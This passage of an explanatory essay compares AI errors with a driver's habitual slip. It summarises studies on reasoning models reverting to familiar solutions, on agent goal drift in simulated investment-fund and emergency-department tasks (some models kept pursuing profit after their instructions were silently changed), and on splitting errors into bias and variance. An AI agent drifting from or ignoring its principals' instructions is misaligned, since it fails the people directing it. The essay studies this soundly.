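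Without reminders, the same model got 75.4 and 88.0 per cent on the original problems by the same measure. So even the best wording closed only about a quarter of the gap, and with so few problems, some of the improvement on the AIME set could be chance. The original and altered problems may also differ in difficulty, so the gap is an imperfect measure. The reminders were also fairly general. A model told "there are no typing errors" still has to work out which condition it was about to discard, whereas a driver who hears "Moved!" knows exactly what she has overlooked.

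Cutting the model's reasoning short helped more than any reminder. Forcing it to answer after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33.3 to 53.7 per cent. But its score on the original problems fell from 75.4 to 31.1 per cent, so this doesn't work as a general remedy.

In the reasoning models, the familiar solution tends to take over late. When their answers were wrong, the reasoning increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem as it went on. Hardwick's experiments with swapped keys had the opposite result. People gave the old response when they had too little time and the right one when they had more.

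### Agents that drift from their instructions

Many language models now work as agents, taking a long series of actions towards a goal set in their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured whether such agents stray from the goal over time. All the agents they tested drifted more when a task was long, required them to adapt and exposed them to pressure from competing goals. They linked this partly to the agents' growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in their record of the task, so an agent may acquire something like a habit within a single task.

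*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. In a simulated investment fund, an agent has to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urge it to buy shares in low-emission companies. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models stuck to their goal almost perfectly.

The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's full record after it had drifted and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with extended thinking, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Each experiment had ten runs, and most models varied a lot between runs.

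A model that names the right goal and doesn't achieve it sounds a lot like the driver. But part of the effect comes from what the score measures. If S is the money in shares that fit the goal, M the money in shares that don't, and T the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Suppose a model inherits 80 units in the wrong shares and puts 20 new units into the right ones. Its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100, or 0.8, although every share it bought was the right kind. In a version where the goal was supposed to switch after 32 rounds, several models likewise spent each new budget correctly but failed to sell the old shares.

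Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agents to use the whole budget, and the same models had fully recovered in other settings. That recovery suggests the agents were capable of selling the shares. But their behaviour doesn't fit a wrong goal very well either, since an agent that still wanted low emissions would have kept buying the old kind of share. Saying that the agents started doing the right thing but left the earlier error in place describes their behaviour better than calling it goal misgeneralization or a capability failure.

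In the experiment most like the moved-house case, each model worked from its own record rather than another agent's. It pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions, without announcing the change, to make the goal reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with extended thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The driver knew that she had moved, but it isn't clear whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the new instruction or had given more weight to what they had been doing.

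When the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently correct, so it may have misunderstood the task before. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where agents only had to put patients in order, nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, although the researchers ran each experiment there only five times.

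### Consistent and erratic errors

If a model fails once, it may be because it reliably does the wrong thing in that situation or because it happened to go wrong that time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same error and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variance. They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with something more like an industrial accident.

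The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but even on the same question, longer attempts were considerably more erratic than shorter ones and about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

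The same division applies to the driver's errors. Suppose each trip scores 1 if she goes to the old house first and 0 if she drives straight to the new one. With 3 wrong trips in 20, her average error is 0.15. The bias squared is 0.0225, which leaves 0.1275 for the variance. Variance is therefore 85 per cent of her error, and by this measure she looks accident-prone, with no particular wrong goal.

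Yet all three wrong trips ended at the same house. Treating each destination as a separate answer barely changes the result. Three trips to the old house are 85 per cent erratic, and three trips to three different wrong places are 90 per cent erratic. If we count only the four evenings when she was preoccupied, on three of which she went wrong, the erratic share falls to 25 per cent. A capture error happens at erratic times but takes a very consistent form, so whether we classify it as erratic depends mostly on whether we know what triggers it.

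The same difficulty affects the altered riddles, which the models answered correctly about half the time. A model that always fails on half the riddles would get the same score as one that fails half the time on every riddle. The first model's errors would be entirely consistent, while half of the second model's error would be erratic. Either model could be failing because it gives a familiar answer.

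Consistent error isn't always a sign of a goal, either. A model that never learned some fact of chemistry may pick the same wrong answer every time, which would count as bias even though the cause is a lack of knowledge. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers because they needed a standard to measure bias against, and they acknowledge that hidden goals are harder to study with such tasks.

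Averaging several attempts reduces erratic error. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers at a time, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. This works for questions a model can answer again from scratch, but they point out that it is usually impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be reset. The driver would probably find the right destination if she could repeat the drive home 32 times and choose the place she reached most often, but she makes the trip only once and has already finished it when she sees the stranger's car.
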